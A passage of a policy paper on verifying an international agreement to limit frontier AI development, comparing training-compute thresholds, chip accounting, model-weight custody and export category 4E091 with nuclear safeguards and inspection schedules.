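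But the draft leaves open how models that predate the agreement may be used as teachers. It limits further training of those models to 10^23 FLOP. A new student trained on their outputs is a different model, so its pre-training could use up to 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could still stop such a run, because runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could leave distillation off that list.

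The paper proposes two remedies, which are to regulate every student whose teacher was above the threshold, or to divide the threshold by the computation saved. It puts that saving at up to about ten times, which would lower the European limit for distilled models to 10^24. The evidence for a single factor of ten is weak. In one set of experiments it cites, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less computation, a factor of two and a half. Another model needed 50 times less. Some of the other figures compare the sizes of teacher and student rather than the computation used to train them.

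Looking at the teacher model is therefore better than adjusting the number, provided that the treaty defines teaching. Almost any new model learns from some AI-written text, because the internet is full of it, so a workable clause would cover deliberate training on the outputs of an identified model above some share of the training data. "Distillation" on its own is too vague. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says people use the word for very different things, and prefers "drafting", as in cycling, for all the ways in which Chinese laboratories benefit from following American ones. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow. Some of that benefit comes from published ideas, stolen secrets and proven efficiency gains, which a clause on teachers would not cover.

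Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding untrained weights and training it further. Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings of 20 to 76 per cent over training from scratch. A running total would include the compute from both stages, but it could stay below the threshold even if the enlarged model matched one trained from scratch above it.

### Compute accounting

All these definitions depend on figures that developers supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check the training computation a developer reports, or to find out whether the developer has reported every run.

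Compute accounting is a method for doing so, and it resembles the material balance in a nuclear plant. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets it out, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors verify the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. In outline:

unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − verified use − verified idle time

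A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a run needs about 2.8 million chip-hours to reach the limit, because each chip performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour on the draft treaty's assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at half the theoretical speed). If inspectors verify 19 million chip-hours, the remaining 2.6 million are too few for a banned run, but if they verify only 18 million, the remaining 3.6 million could hide one.

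The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. An inspector who expected 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent efficiency would calculate that the run needs 7 million chip-hours and wrongly accept the second set of accounts. Inspectors must therefore assume the highest efficiency that the operator could achieve. Estimating that efficiency for a given job on a given cluster is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

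Larger data centres are harder to clear. With 100,000 H100s, the same forbidden run would use only 1.3 per cent of the quarter's chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for almost 99 per cent of them to rule it out. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large reprocessing plants, where a small percentage error in measurement can exceed a significant quantity. Inspectors would also have to add up the unexplained hours across sites and periods. The operator who left 2.6 million chip-hours unexplained in one quarter would have enough for the run if it did the same in the next, since a developer can pause a run and resume it later.

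A further complication is that chips often do the same calculation twice. Engineers usually estimate a run's computation as six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data), with two used to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 200 billion weights that learns from 8.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^25 operations, called its model FLOP. To save memory, the software may discard intermediate results and calculate them again, which raises the six operations to as many as eight. Hardware failures add more, because the developer has to return to the last saved copy and repeat the lost work. The chips might perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations in total, called the hardware FLOP.

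Suppose the developer declares 10^25 FLOP and the agreement's limit is 1.2 × 10^25. Whether the run is legal depends on which kind of FLOP the limit refers to. The draft treaty counts "mathematical operations done", which suggests hardware FLOP. That would penalise developers for having unreliable machines. The limit should be in model FLOP, which are a better guide to what the model has learned. The accounts have to be in hardware FLOP or chip-hours, because those measure how much the chips were used. A developer could exploit the gap between the two by blaming repeated calculations for 5 × 10^24 operations that it really used on a second model. Baker and colleagues treat duplicated operations as a specific problem for compute accounting and outline ways to handle it.

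Inspectors could check the declared jobs by rerunning parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust. This would also show how much repetition the software needs. Baker and colleagues would add sensors such as power meters, so that inspectors can compare the declared jobs with an independent estimate of the total. Neither method is ready. No such data centre exists, and building one would probably be difficult, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

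Inspectors could save much of this work if they only had to establish that a job was not training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers using signs such as power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in those tests had nothing to hide, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises one kind of work as another.

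A physical restriction would be harder to evade. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links can carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train together. On the draft treaty's assumptions, 128 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors could largely ignore such groups if the ban were set at that level. The draft sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, which a single group could reach in about 90 days.

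A more radical proposal would build the restriction into the chip. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote a working paper from October 2026. They want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train new frontier models, for perhaps ten years, and to make "inference-only" chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires. Inspectors could leave these chips out of the training accounts, but would still have to include the training-capable chips already in data centres.

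### Capability gained after training

The most damaging objection to attaching the mandate to training runs is that a model's performance also depends on how much computation it uses for each answer. A developer or user can get better results from the same model by, for example, having it write a thousand solutions and keep the best one.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation to produce an answer improves performance roughly as much as a hundredfold increase in training computation. On that estimate, a model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft treaty permits, could perform like one trained with 10^26. General performance then levels off, but gains continue in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer can match a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training computation.

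These estimates rest partly on experiments in which someone could check the answers, for example by running a program to see if it works. Generating a thousand business plans is less useful if nobody can tell which is best. The cost also limits how people can use the method. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, a thousandfold increase makes it ten dollars, which is too much for a service with millions of users but trivial for someone who needs a single working cyberattack. A training limit therefore restricts mass deployment of a powerful system more effectively than it restricts a few determined users.

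Pistillo and Villalobos recommend taking inference into account when calculating thresholds. This is hard to do within the definition of a training run, because inference happens after the run has ended and is often done by someone else. A model that was legal when training ended could become illegal later because a customer paid for longer answers. The definition can cover inference that feeds back into training, such as attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data. Other inference would need separate rules on large-scale use. Scher and colleagues concede that their framework concentrates on preventing training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They see this as a reason to act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run at all.

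Another response is to measure a model's capabilities instead of the computation used to train it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Developers could pass a threshold only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. Testing the finished model would catch gains from distillation, merging and fine-tuning, whatever the developer called them. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity alone would miss some of the gains that matter most. And a developer knows the score only once training is under way. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's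 capabilities before training it. An agreement could use both, with computation determining when a developer must declare a run and tests on partly trained versions determining whether the run may continue.

### Regulating the developer instead

Some critics would stop using the training run as the trigger for regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop frontier models, which the law could identify by, for example, their spending on AI research. A company's duties would then not depend on where one run ends and the next begins, and could cover its security, its internal use of unreleased models, and improvements that involve no training. SB 53 partly takes this approach by reserving its heavier duties for frontier developers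 with annual revenue above $500 million, and Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test.

Tests of revenue or spending suit a domestic law better than a treaty. A military laboratory has no revenue, and a government can keep its spending secret. A treaty that applied only to large companies would leave out the government projects that rival states are most likely to worry about. Revenue tests can also miss a private developer, which may have rich backers but few sales. Companies can also split up to stay under a revenue threshold, which is why SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue.

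The agreement would also lose its numerical checks. Inspectors can compare a run with a limit and chip-hours with a register, but they have no similar way to establish that a company is behaving responsibly. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they maintain that the process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That will be easier for some parts of the process than for others. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to determine when the automation of AI research would pose severe risks, and to prepare incentives for companies that pass that point to shift resources away from the riskiest work. Automated research may well become states' greatest fear. But an inspector would need access to a company's internal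 work to judge how much of its research is automated, and two inspectors might disagree.

A drafter can use the training run to identify the developer. Anyone who carries out a run above the threshold, including a ministry or an army, would become a declared developer with continuing duties, such as reporting later training and large-scale internal use. This approach avoids the revenue test and covers activities that the definition of a run leaves out. It does not cover someone who obtains a copy of the finished model, because they can use it without training anything.

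## Attaching the mandate to model weights

An agreement could instead attach to the model weights, which still exist after the training run has ended and the chips are being used for other work. Of the four candidates, weights are the closest to the danger because they only need to be run.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, made the case for controlling model weights. Outsiders can often read about or work out a model's architecture and supporting code, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. A thief can get the result in one transfer. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards developers build in, such as those that make a chatbot refuse to help with a chemical weapon. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's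 weights might be able to use all of its capabilities permanently.

### Why the accounts would always balance

Nuclear accountancy can detect diversion because uranium taken to a secret plant is missing from the declared one. Suppose an AI developer declares four stored copies of a model, and an employee copies one of them onto a portable drive. At the next inspection, the records show an opening stock of four and no changes, and the inspectors find four files. The accounts balance even though a fifth copy has left the building.

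Counting copies of the weights more carefully would not help, because developers routinely make new ones. If one copy of a model runs on 16 chips, a service with 10,000 chips can hold 625 copies in memory, and the number rises and falls with customer demand. A log of every copy would miss secret ones, because the people who make them will not record them.

The significant quantity does not carry over either. A state that diverts plutonium needs about 8 kilograms, and if it takes them in small amounts, inspectors have several chances to notice. One copy of a model's weights gives the thief the whole capability, and a second copy adds almost nothing. The theft can also be over within hours, whereas the shortest conversion time the IAEA works with is seven to ten days. For a model with a trillion weights, the arithmetic is as follows:

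| Bits per weight | File size | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second | H100s needed to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 25 |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 7 |

Running the model takes some extra memory for the text it is processing, so the last column is a minimum. Even so, the 8-bit version could run on 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty on superintelligence leaves unmonitored. Someone with a stolen model could therefore use it on two eight-chip servers without owning a covered cluster. Two servers can answer only a limited number of users at once, which would be a serious handicap for a company but would hardly hinder a group planning a single attack.

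If police recover a stolen container of plutonium, the thief no longer has it, but if they recover a stolen drive of model weights, they can't tell whether the thief copied it first. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this as a reason for examining every export of advanced weights, since after a single diversion it would be difficult to stop the weights spreading around the world.

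### How the nuclear system treats knowledge

In this respect, weights are more like a bomb design than like uranium. Comprehensive safeguards apply to nuclear material and do not require states to submit an inventory of weapon drawings. Other rules cover weapons knowledge. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others make nuclear weapons, secrecy laws such as the US Atomic Energy Act restrict access to weapons data, and export controls cover technical information as well as equipment.

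A Swiss case shows why counting documents would not work. In 2008 the Swiss government announced that it had destroyed files that investigators had seized from a family of engineers linked to the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan. The files included plans for nuclear weapons, and the IAEA supervised the destruction. The next year the government disclosed that copies had turned up in the federal prosecutor's archive.

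Nuclear safeguards can still work after a weapon design leaks, because the design is useless without fissile material. A state that wants plutonium needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Stolen model weights are also useless without chips, but running them takes only a few servers, which many firms and universities already own.

### Export category 4E091

The best legal precedent for a duty attached to weights is category 4E091 of the US export control list, which the AI Diffusion Rule created in January 2025. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes it as the first export control on model weights in those rules. The "E" means that officials classified weights as technology, alongside technical know-how, rather than as software, which has the letter "D".

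The category covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, and defined parameters as any values a model learns during training. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination. BIS would normally have refused it, except for 19 trusted destinations, a list that included the United States. Companies headquartered in those places could also have kept weights elsewhere without a licence if they met set security conditions, but not in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China.

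The rule let people anywhere use a model over the internet while its weights stayed on a secure server. A treaty could adopt the same distinction between holding the weights and using the model, which would exempt ordinary customers. The mandate would then barely cover what people do with a model through its official service.

4E091 also covered weights made abroad if the developer had trained them on chips subject to American export controls. Further training on other chips would not have exempted them. The United States could claim this authority because its rules already covered the chips, whereas a treaty would cover weights directly in every member state.

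BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weights of less heavily trained models were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would have been ineffective. It also exempted all published weights, whatever their size, and the weights of any closed model trained with fewer operations than the best published methods would need to match the most capable published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would be exempt. Later improvements in training methods could not lower that figure.

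The second exclusion makes sense for an export control, because nobody has much reason to steal a model when a better one can be downloaded. But it makes the scope of the control depend on what other people publish. A Chinese company could have removed American models from the list by releasing a stronger one for download. In a treaty, the same clause would let a state outside the agreement reduce its members' obligations.

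Companies never had to comply with 4E091. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but compliance was not due until 15 May, and on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the executive branch for Congress, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, although officials were acting as if they had rescinded it. The department formally repealed it with the remote-access rule of November 2026.

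That replacement deals with chips and access to them, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explain. The Commerce Department called the whole framework "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and most of the public argument was about chip sales, so the framework's replacement does not show that officials tried to control weights and failed. 4E091 gives a drafter carefully worked-out wording, but there is no record of how well anyone could enforce it.

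### When modified weights become a new object

Uranium stays in the safeguards accounts when a plant turns it from a gas into a solid, because it is still the same uranium. It is harder to say whether model weights are still the same after someone changes them. If an agreement recognised only exact copies of a registered file, an operator could escape it by changing one number in a trillion. The agreement needs a rule of descent, under which any model made from registered weights is registered too.

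Fine-tuning is the simplest case. 4E091 added the operations used for later training to those used for the original run, so a covered model could not fall out of the category. Stripping out a model's safeguards can take very little computation, so a treaty that excluded small modifications would miss some of the most dangerous ones.

The American rule was much looser for models built from published weights. These became subject to control only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. In the example above, where that number is 3 × 10^26, a developer could have added 7.5 × 10^25 operations to a published model and exported the result without a licence. A drafter who borrows this clause should copy it from the legal text, because the rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.

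Compressing a model changes nearly every number in its weight file. The most common method, quantisation, rounds each weight to fewer bits, which can halve the file's size while barely changing the model's behaviour. BIS listed quantisation and fine-tuning as techniques that did not remove foreign-made weights from control. A treaty should apply the same rule to all weights, since a compressed copy is easier to smuggle and runs on fewer chips.

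4E091 had no explicit clause on merging two models. Under a rule of descent, the merged model could take the status of whichever parent is under stricter control. This would prevent an operator from removing a registered model from control by merging in a small amount of an unregistered one.

Distillation is the hardest case because the student model may have no weights in common with its teacher. The American text went further than the European one on this. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the teacher's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train the teacher counted as well. Suppose a developer trains a secret teacher with 9 × 10^25 operations and a student with 2 × 10^25, a fifth of which use the teacher's output. The student is covered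 because its total is at least 1.1 × 10^26, although neither model would reach the threshold by itself.

A developer could avoid the clause by keeping the teacher's share just under 10 per cent, or by publishing the generated data, which took it out of the calculation. An inspector also cannot apply the clause by looking at the student's weights. The inspector needs records of how the developer trained the student, so an agreement that attaches to weights would still need some rights over training.

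A rule of descent could also make the register too large to manage, given how many modified versions of Llama alone exist. It makes sense to register each family as one entry, covering the original model and everything made from it. BIS similarly treated a teacher model's saved checkpoints and fine-tuned variants as a single model. Holders would then report a new variant only when it passed to someone new or came from a substantial amount of further training.

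### Published weights

Custody rules cannot apply to weights that anyone may download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, perfectly securing a closed model's weights would keep comparable capabilities from the rest of the world for about four months, unless the agreement also restricted publishing weights.

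Horowitz and Kahn see this as a general reason not to copy nuclear controls. Companies earn money by making their models widely available, and if open models that follow a little behind are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military purposes, there is no small group of firms to control. This is a strong objection to a mandate over weights. It would be weaker if an agreement limited new training everywhere, because open models also come from training runs and would stop improving along with closed ones. A four-month lag may also be useful. For example, if a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, defenders could use the time to repair them.

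BIS decided in January 2025 that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Independent researchers use open weights to study safety, and small companies use them to build products, such as translation tools, that the leading developers do not offer. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption freed no model it knew of from the controls at the time.

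*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, takes the opposite approach. Nobody can recall a released model, so the treaty restricts further training of it, with a post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. That is about 2 per cent of the compute used to train the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). The American rule would have allowed at least 250 times as much post-training compute.

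The cap would stop a laboratory from turning a released model into something much stronger, but it would do little to prevent misuse. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, 16 H100s outside any monitored facility could perform 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, and removing a model's safeguards would take far less computation. Inspectors can't prevent either once a model is public.

The last opportunity to act is therefore before publication. Baker and colleagues consider a rule requiring developers to test a frontier model for how much it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely. Testers of open-weight models should assume that users will remove the safeguards, and should test a version without them.

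### What a register of models could still do

An agreement could require each developer to register its covered models, listing each model's family, where its weights are held and who is responsible for them. Each entry would include a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the weights file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one weight produces a completely different one. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so an international body could keep the whole register without holding any weights that could be stolen.

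Fingerprints, or hashes of the weights, would be most useful for connecting one check with another. If inspectors test a model in March, they can confirm in June that the file in the data centre is the one they tested. A hash can't identify a stolen model that someone has fine-tuned or compressed. Investigators could instead compare the suspect model's weights with the original's, since light fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. A developer could also train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions, which investigators could then put to a suspect model. A careful thief might train the answers away, and both methods require investigators to find the suspect model first.

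Custody rules would have to focus on how weights could leave a building. A service that sends ten million written answers a day, at two kilobytes each, sends out only 20 gigabytes. If a meter capped outgoing data at 25 gigabytes a day, a thief who used all of the spare 5 gigabytes would need 200 days to remove a terabyte. A service that produces video would need a much looser cap, because its legitimate traffic could exceed the size of the weights within hours. A cap also wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the site would need searches and locked storage too.

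These measures suit a state that wants to protect its models from outsiders. Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect violations by the state itself, and a government that wanted to pass a model to its army would control the guards, the meter and the doors. Inspectors would therefore have to install and read their own meters, as the IAEA does with its seals and cameras. They would also need to know where every registered copy was, including backups.

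A thief could still hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers by having the model choose certain words over others. One defence is to rerun a sample of questions on the registered weights and see whether the answers match. The same check can show whether an operator is running the model it declared. But answers may differ even when the weights are the same, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation.

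Two other proposed methods would not depend on sampling answers. Security features built into the chip could record what it loads and runs, for inspectors to compare with the register. Devices attached to the cables could intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the declared work. Operators could fit some versions of these devices to existing hardware, while chips without adequate security features might need replacing. The first method requires trust in the chip's suppliers, and both need considerable research before they could withstand a determined state. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology, and could expose a secret transfer that left no technical trace.

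All of this applies to models that a state has declared. Inspectors could establish that a particular data centre runs a registered model, but they could never certify that the state has no undeclared models, because a model file could be stored on a drive anywhere. They would have a reasonable chance of finding such a model only if the state ran it for many users, which takes many chips.

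## Setting the starting point, the exempt quantity and the end of control

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, states report trade in uranium from an early stage, keep full accounts once it is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, and stop accounting for it when nobody can practicably recover it. The drafters of an AI agreement have to set the same points. The AI production chain has about nine possible starting points, from the machines that print chips to the release of a finished model.

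### Before the first sale

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers, and only ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. If control started with these machines, inspectors would learn of a new advanced factory well before it produced a chip, but they would miss chips already in use and factories that rely on older machines, as China's SMIC has done to make 7-nanometre chips. ASML and a few chipmakers would have to make the declarations. The chipmakers also use the machines to make phone processors, so much of what they declared would have nothing to do with AI.

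The next stage is fabrication, which happens separately for processors and high-bandwidth memory. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. Starting control here would cover new chips before anyone could divert them and burden only a handful of companies, though it too would miss existing chips. It would also put many of the first inspections in Taiwan, which most governments don't recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. Beijing would have to accept a similar arrangement for chips.

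Counting is harder in a chip factory than in a data centre because each wafer carries dozens of large processors and some of them are defective. If each wafer holds 60 processors and 42 of them work, a factory that reports only 40 can sell two unrecorded processors per wafer, much as a uranium plant can pass off a small theft as measurement error.

At the packaging plant, the manufacturer joins the processor to its memory and tests the result. Inspectors there could count finished items and check their performance. But if control began only at this stage, a state could send loose processors and memory to a secret packaging line. The burden would fall on TSMC again, and on the other firms that package and test chips.

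### From sale to deployment

Control could start at the first sale, which would reveal the buyer but give distributors more paperwork. A rule that started there would miss chips that never change hands, such as the TPUs that Google installs in its own data centres. Starting at installation would show where chips are in use, and data-centre operators would do the reporting, but a state could keep any number of boxed chips in a warehouse without declaring them. Starting when the chips are networked would spare the owners of isolated machines from reporting, but a state could assemble a large cluster and leave it undeclared until it wired the machines together.

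Setting the starting point at the beginning of a training run would place the duties on developers, not on other chip owners. Inspectors would learn what a developer plans to do, provided the developer reports the run.

Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a failure. The first checkpoint is the earliest version that evaluators can test. The draft treaty lets its technical body ask for checkpoints and order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. However, the developer chooses when to save, and sharing a checkpoint means trusting outsiders with valuable weights. On the draft's assumptions about speed, a cluster of 50,000 H100s that saved once an hour would perform about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP before the first checkpoint existed, nearly a fifth of what the draft allows for a whole run.

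Deployment is the easiest stage to see, because companies advertise their services. Control that began there would burden the companies that offer models to the public but miss any model that a company or ministry uses only internally. It would also begin after thieves had had a chance to copy the weights.

### Where the full accounts should begin

Article VI of the draft treaty starts monitoring at fabrication. The monitoring covers processors and memory, as well as testing, packaging and assembly, and follows each chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. If inspectors can't track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips until they can. If a factory closes or switches to other work, monitoring ends once the technical body has overseen the change.

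*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* supports starting with chips instead of looking for data centres, because hidden sites may be difficult to detect and several small ones may be able to train a model together. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also place controls on chip fabrication, and add controls on distribution and on users' access to computing power. They take most of their mechanisms from the first paper, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence.

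Fabrication is a good stage for a first report but a poor one for full accounts. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by features such as large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, but a processor still on its wafer does not yet have that memory attached. To identify it, inspectors would have to consult design files, which are among the industry's most valuable secrets.

A better rule would start full accounting when a chip that meets the agreement's performance definition leaves the plant that packaged and tested it, or enters a member state from outside the system. Like paragraph 34(c) of the IAEA text, this rule would apply once an item meets a quality standard and a specified event occurs. Factories further upstream would report only totals for processors that passed, processors that failed and memory stacks shipped. Inspectors could compare those totals with the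 number of packaged chips, and a secret packaging line would show up as a discrepancy.

The nuclear sequence of light duties followed by heavier ones might then look like this for AI:

| Stage | Duty |
|---|---|
| Lithography and other manufacturing tools | Notice of transfers, or prior approval |
| Processor and memory fabrication | Regular totals, including failures |
| Packaging and final test | Full accounts begin for each chip |
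| Sale or other transfer | Both parties report |
| Installation and networking | Site information and inspections, above a size limit |
| Start of a large training run | Declaration and approval |
| First checkpoint | Registration and testing |
| Deployment | Duties only if the agreement restricts use |

The table contains two starting points for full controls, one for chips and one for training runs, because chips do not turn into models.

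Transfers of chipmaking equipment may need more than a notice. The draft presumes approval when one member sends AI chips to another, but every member of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must consent to a transfer of the equipment for making them. A state could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. Its factories could go on making chips for many years, while the chips themselves usually last only a few.

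Some nuclear controls start further upstream than the IAEA's. Under Article 77 of its 1957 treaty, Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, covers ores as well as source and special fissile materials, and Article 79 requires operating records that account for all three. The IAEA looks only for diversion to explosives, but under Euratom's treaty the European Commission checks that users keep to their declared use, and a common agency has rights over the supply of ores. Euratom's members therefore have reasons to count what leaves a mine.

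An AI agreement that rationed chips would have a similar reason to count them from the factory. The draft treaty's Executive Council, for example, may cap annual chip production to stop states from stockpiling chips before they withdraw. An agreement that polices only large training runs has less need for detailed factory accounts.

### A significant quantity for computing

A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, however long a state takes to collect it. The closest AI equivalent is an amount of computation rather than a number of chips, because 390 chips running for a month perform about as much computation as 280,000 running for an hour. If an H100 runs at 8-bit precision and half its theoretical speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, their ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 280,000 chip-hours.

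Nuclear inspectors also have a timeliness goal. The 2001 edition of the IAEA safeguards glossary set target detection times of one month for unirradiated material that a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation, three months for such material in irradiated fuel, and one year for everything else. The IAEA could accept longer intervals if a state had an Additional Protocol and the IAEA had concluded that the state had no undeclared material or activities.

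The next table shows how many H100-equivalents it would take to reach a limit in each of those intervals and in two shorter ones.

| Interval between checks | Limit of 10^24 FLOP | Limit of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 280,000 | 28 million |
| 1 day | 11,700 | 1.2 million |
| 30 days | 390 | 39,000 |
| 90 days | 130 | 13,000 |
| 1 year | 32 | 3,200 |

A complete goal also needs a probability of detection. In 2001 the IAEA planned its sampling for a 90 per cent chance of detection where it wanted a high probability and 20 per cent where a low one was enough. It usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less. Inspectors given only the goal "detect 10^24 FLOP within a month" therefore could not decide how many records to check.

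Neither limit in the table has the physical basis of the plutonium figure. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their ban below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so a developer that crosses it has breached the treaty but hasn't necessarily built superintelligence. The right number would also fall as methods improved. If developers halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a limit that was right at the start would be eight times too high after three years. An AI agreement can have a significant quantity as an agreed planning figure, provided the parties expect to revise it.

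### Fifty thousand chips and a monthly inspection

Suppose a declared data centre has 50,000 H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions, it performs:

50,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The data centre would reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft treaty begins to require approval, in 3.4 minutes, and 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, in 5.6 hours. In the 30 days between monthly inspections, it could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for more than 120 training runs of 10^24 FLOP each. Under the more cautious assumptions of 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent efficiency, it would still reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours.

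Even an inspector alerted immediately could arrive too late. The draft suggests inspection teams should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Twelve hours is more than twice as long as the banned run would take.

The nuclear schedule also has a gap, because a month is three or four times the IAEA's conversion time for plutonium metal. A month is about 130 times as long as the run on the 50,000 chips.

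How serious this is depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the parties feared only models trained with 10^27 FLOP, the same data centre would need about 234 days to train one. Monthly inspections could then catch the training run partway through, if inspectors added up the computation across visits.

If the ban is set near 10^24 FLOP, periodic inspection cannot provide timely detection at a site of this size. Inspectors might discover the run later from tamper-resistant records, but by then the developer could have copied the model elsewhere. The prospect of discovery would still deter some states, and deterrence through the risk of early detection is part of the IAEA's stated objective. But a state that values the model more than its reputation might accept the risk of discovery.

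Such an agreement therefore has to require permission before a run starts and continuous monitoring of the chips while they are in use. The draft treaty requires both. If its technical body decides that inspectors can't tell what the hardware is doing with the available methods, the operator must switch the hardware off and inspectors must verify that it stays off. Periodic visits would still be useful for checking things that change slowly, such as the number of chips in the building or the condition of seals and meters.

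Another option is to split the data centre into isolated groups of 128 chips, which the technical body could require under its power to restrict the links between chips. Monthly inspections would then be frequent enough to find a training run before it reached the ban at 10^24 FLOP, which would take a group about 90 days. They would be too infrequent for the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, which a group could reach in nine days.

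### What the nuclear rules exempt

Some nuclear material remains exempt from most controls even after it passes the starting point. The IAEA text allows a state to request an exemption because of how it uses the material or because the amount is small.

Paragraph 36 covers gram quantities of special fissionable material in the sensing parts of instruments, recoverable nuclear material in non-nuclear products, and plutonium containing more than 80 per cent plutonium-238. Paragraph 37 sets limits for small amounts, including a combined limit of 1 kilogram for special fissionable material. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts towards that limit as its weight multiplied by its enrichment. Below 20 per cent, it counts as its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment, so 80 kilograms at 5 per cent count as 1 kilogram.

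| Material | Most that a state may exempt | Share of one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | One eighth |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 1.1 kg | One twenty-fifth |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 80 kg | About one nineteenth |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5% | 10 tonnes | For natural uranium, all of it |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | 20 tonnes | All of it |
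| Thorium | 20 tonnes | All of it |

The first three rows share one allowance, so a state that exempts a kilogram of plutonium can't also exempt any enriched uranium under paragraph 37. The Board of Governors may raise the limits, but it must raise them equally for all states.

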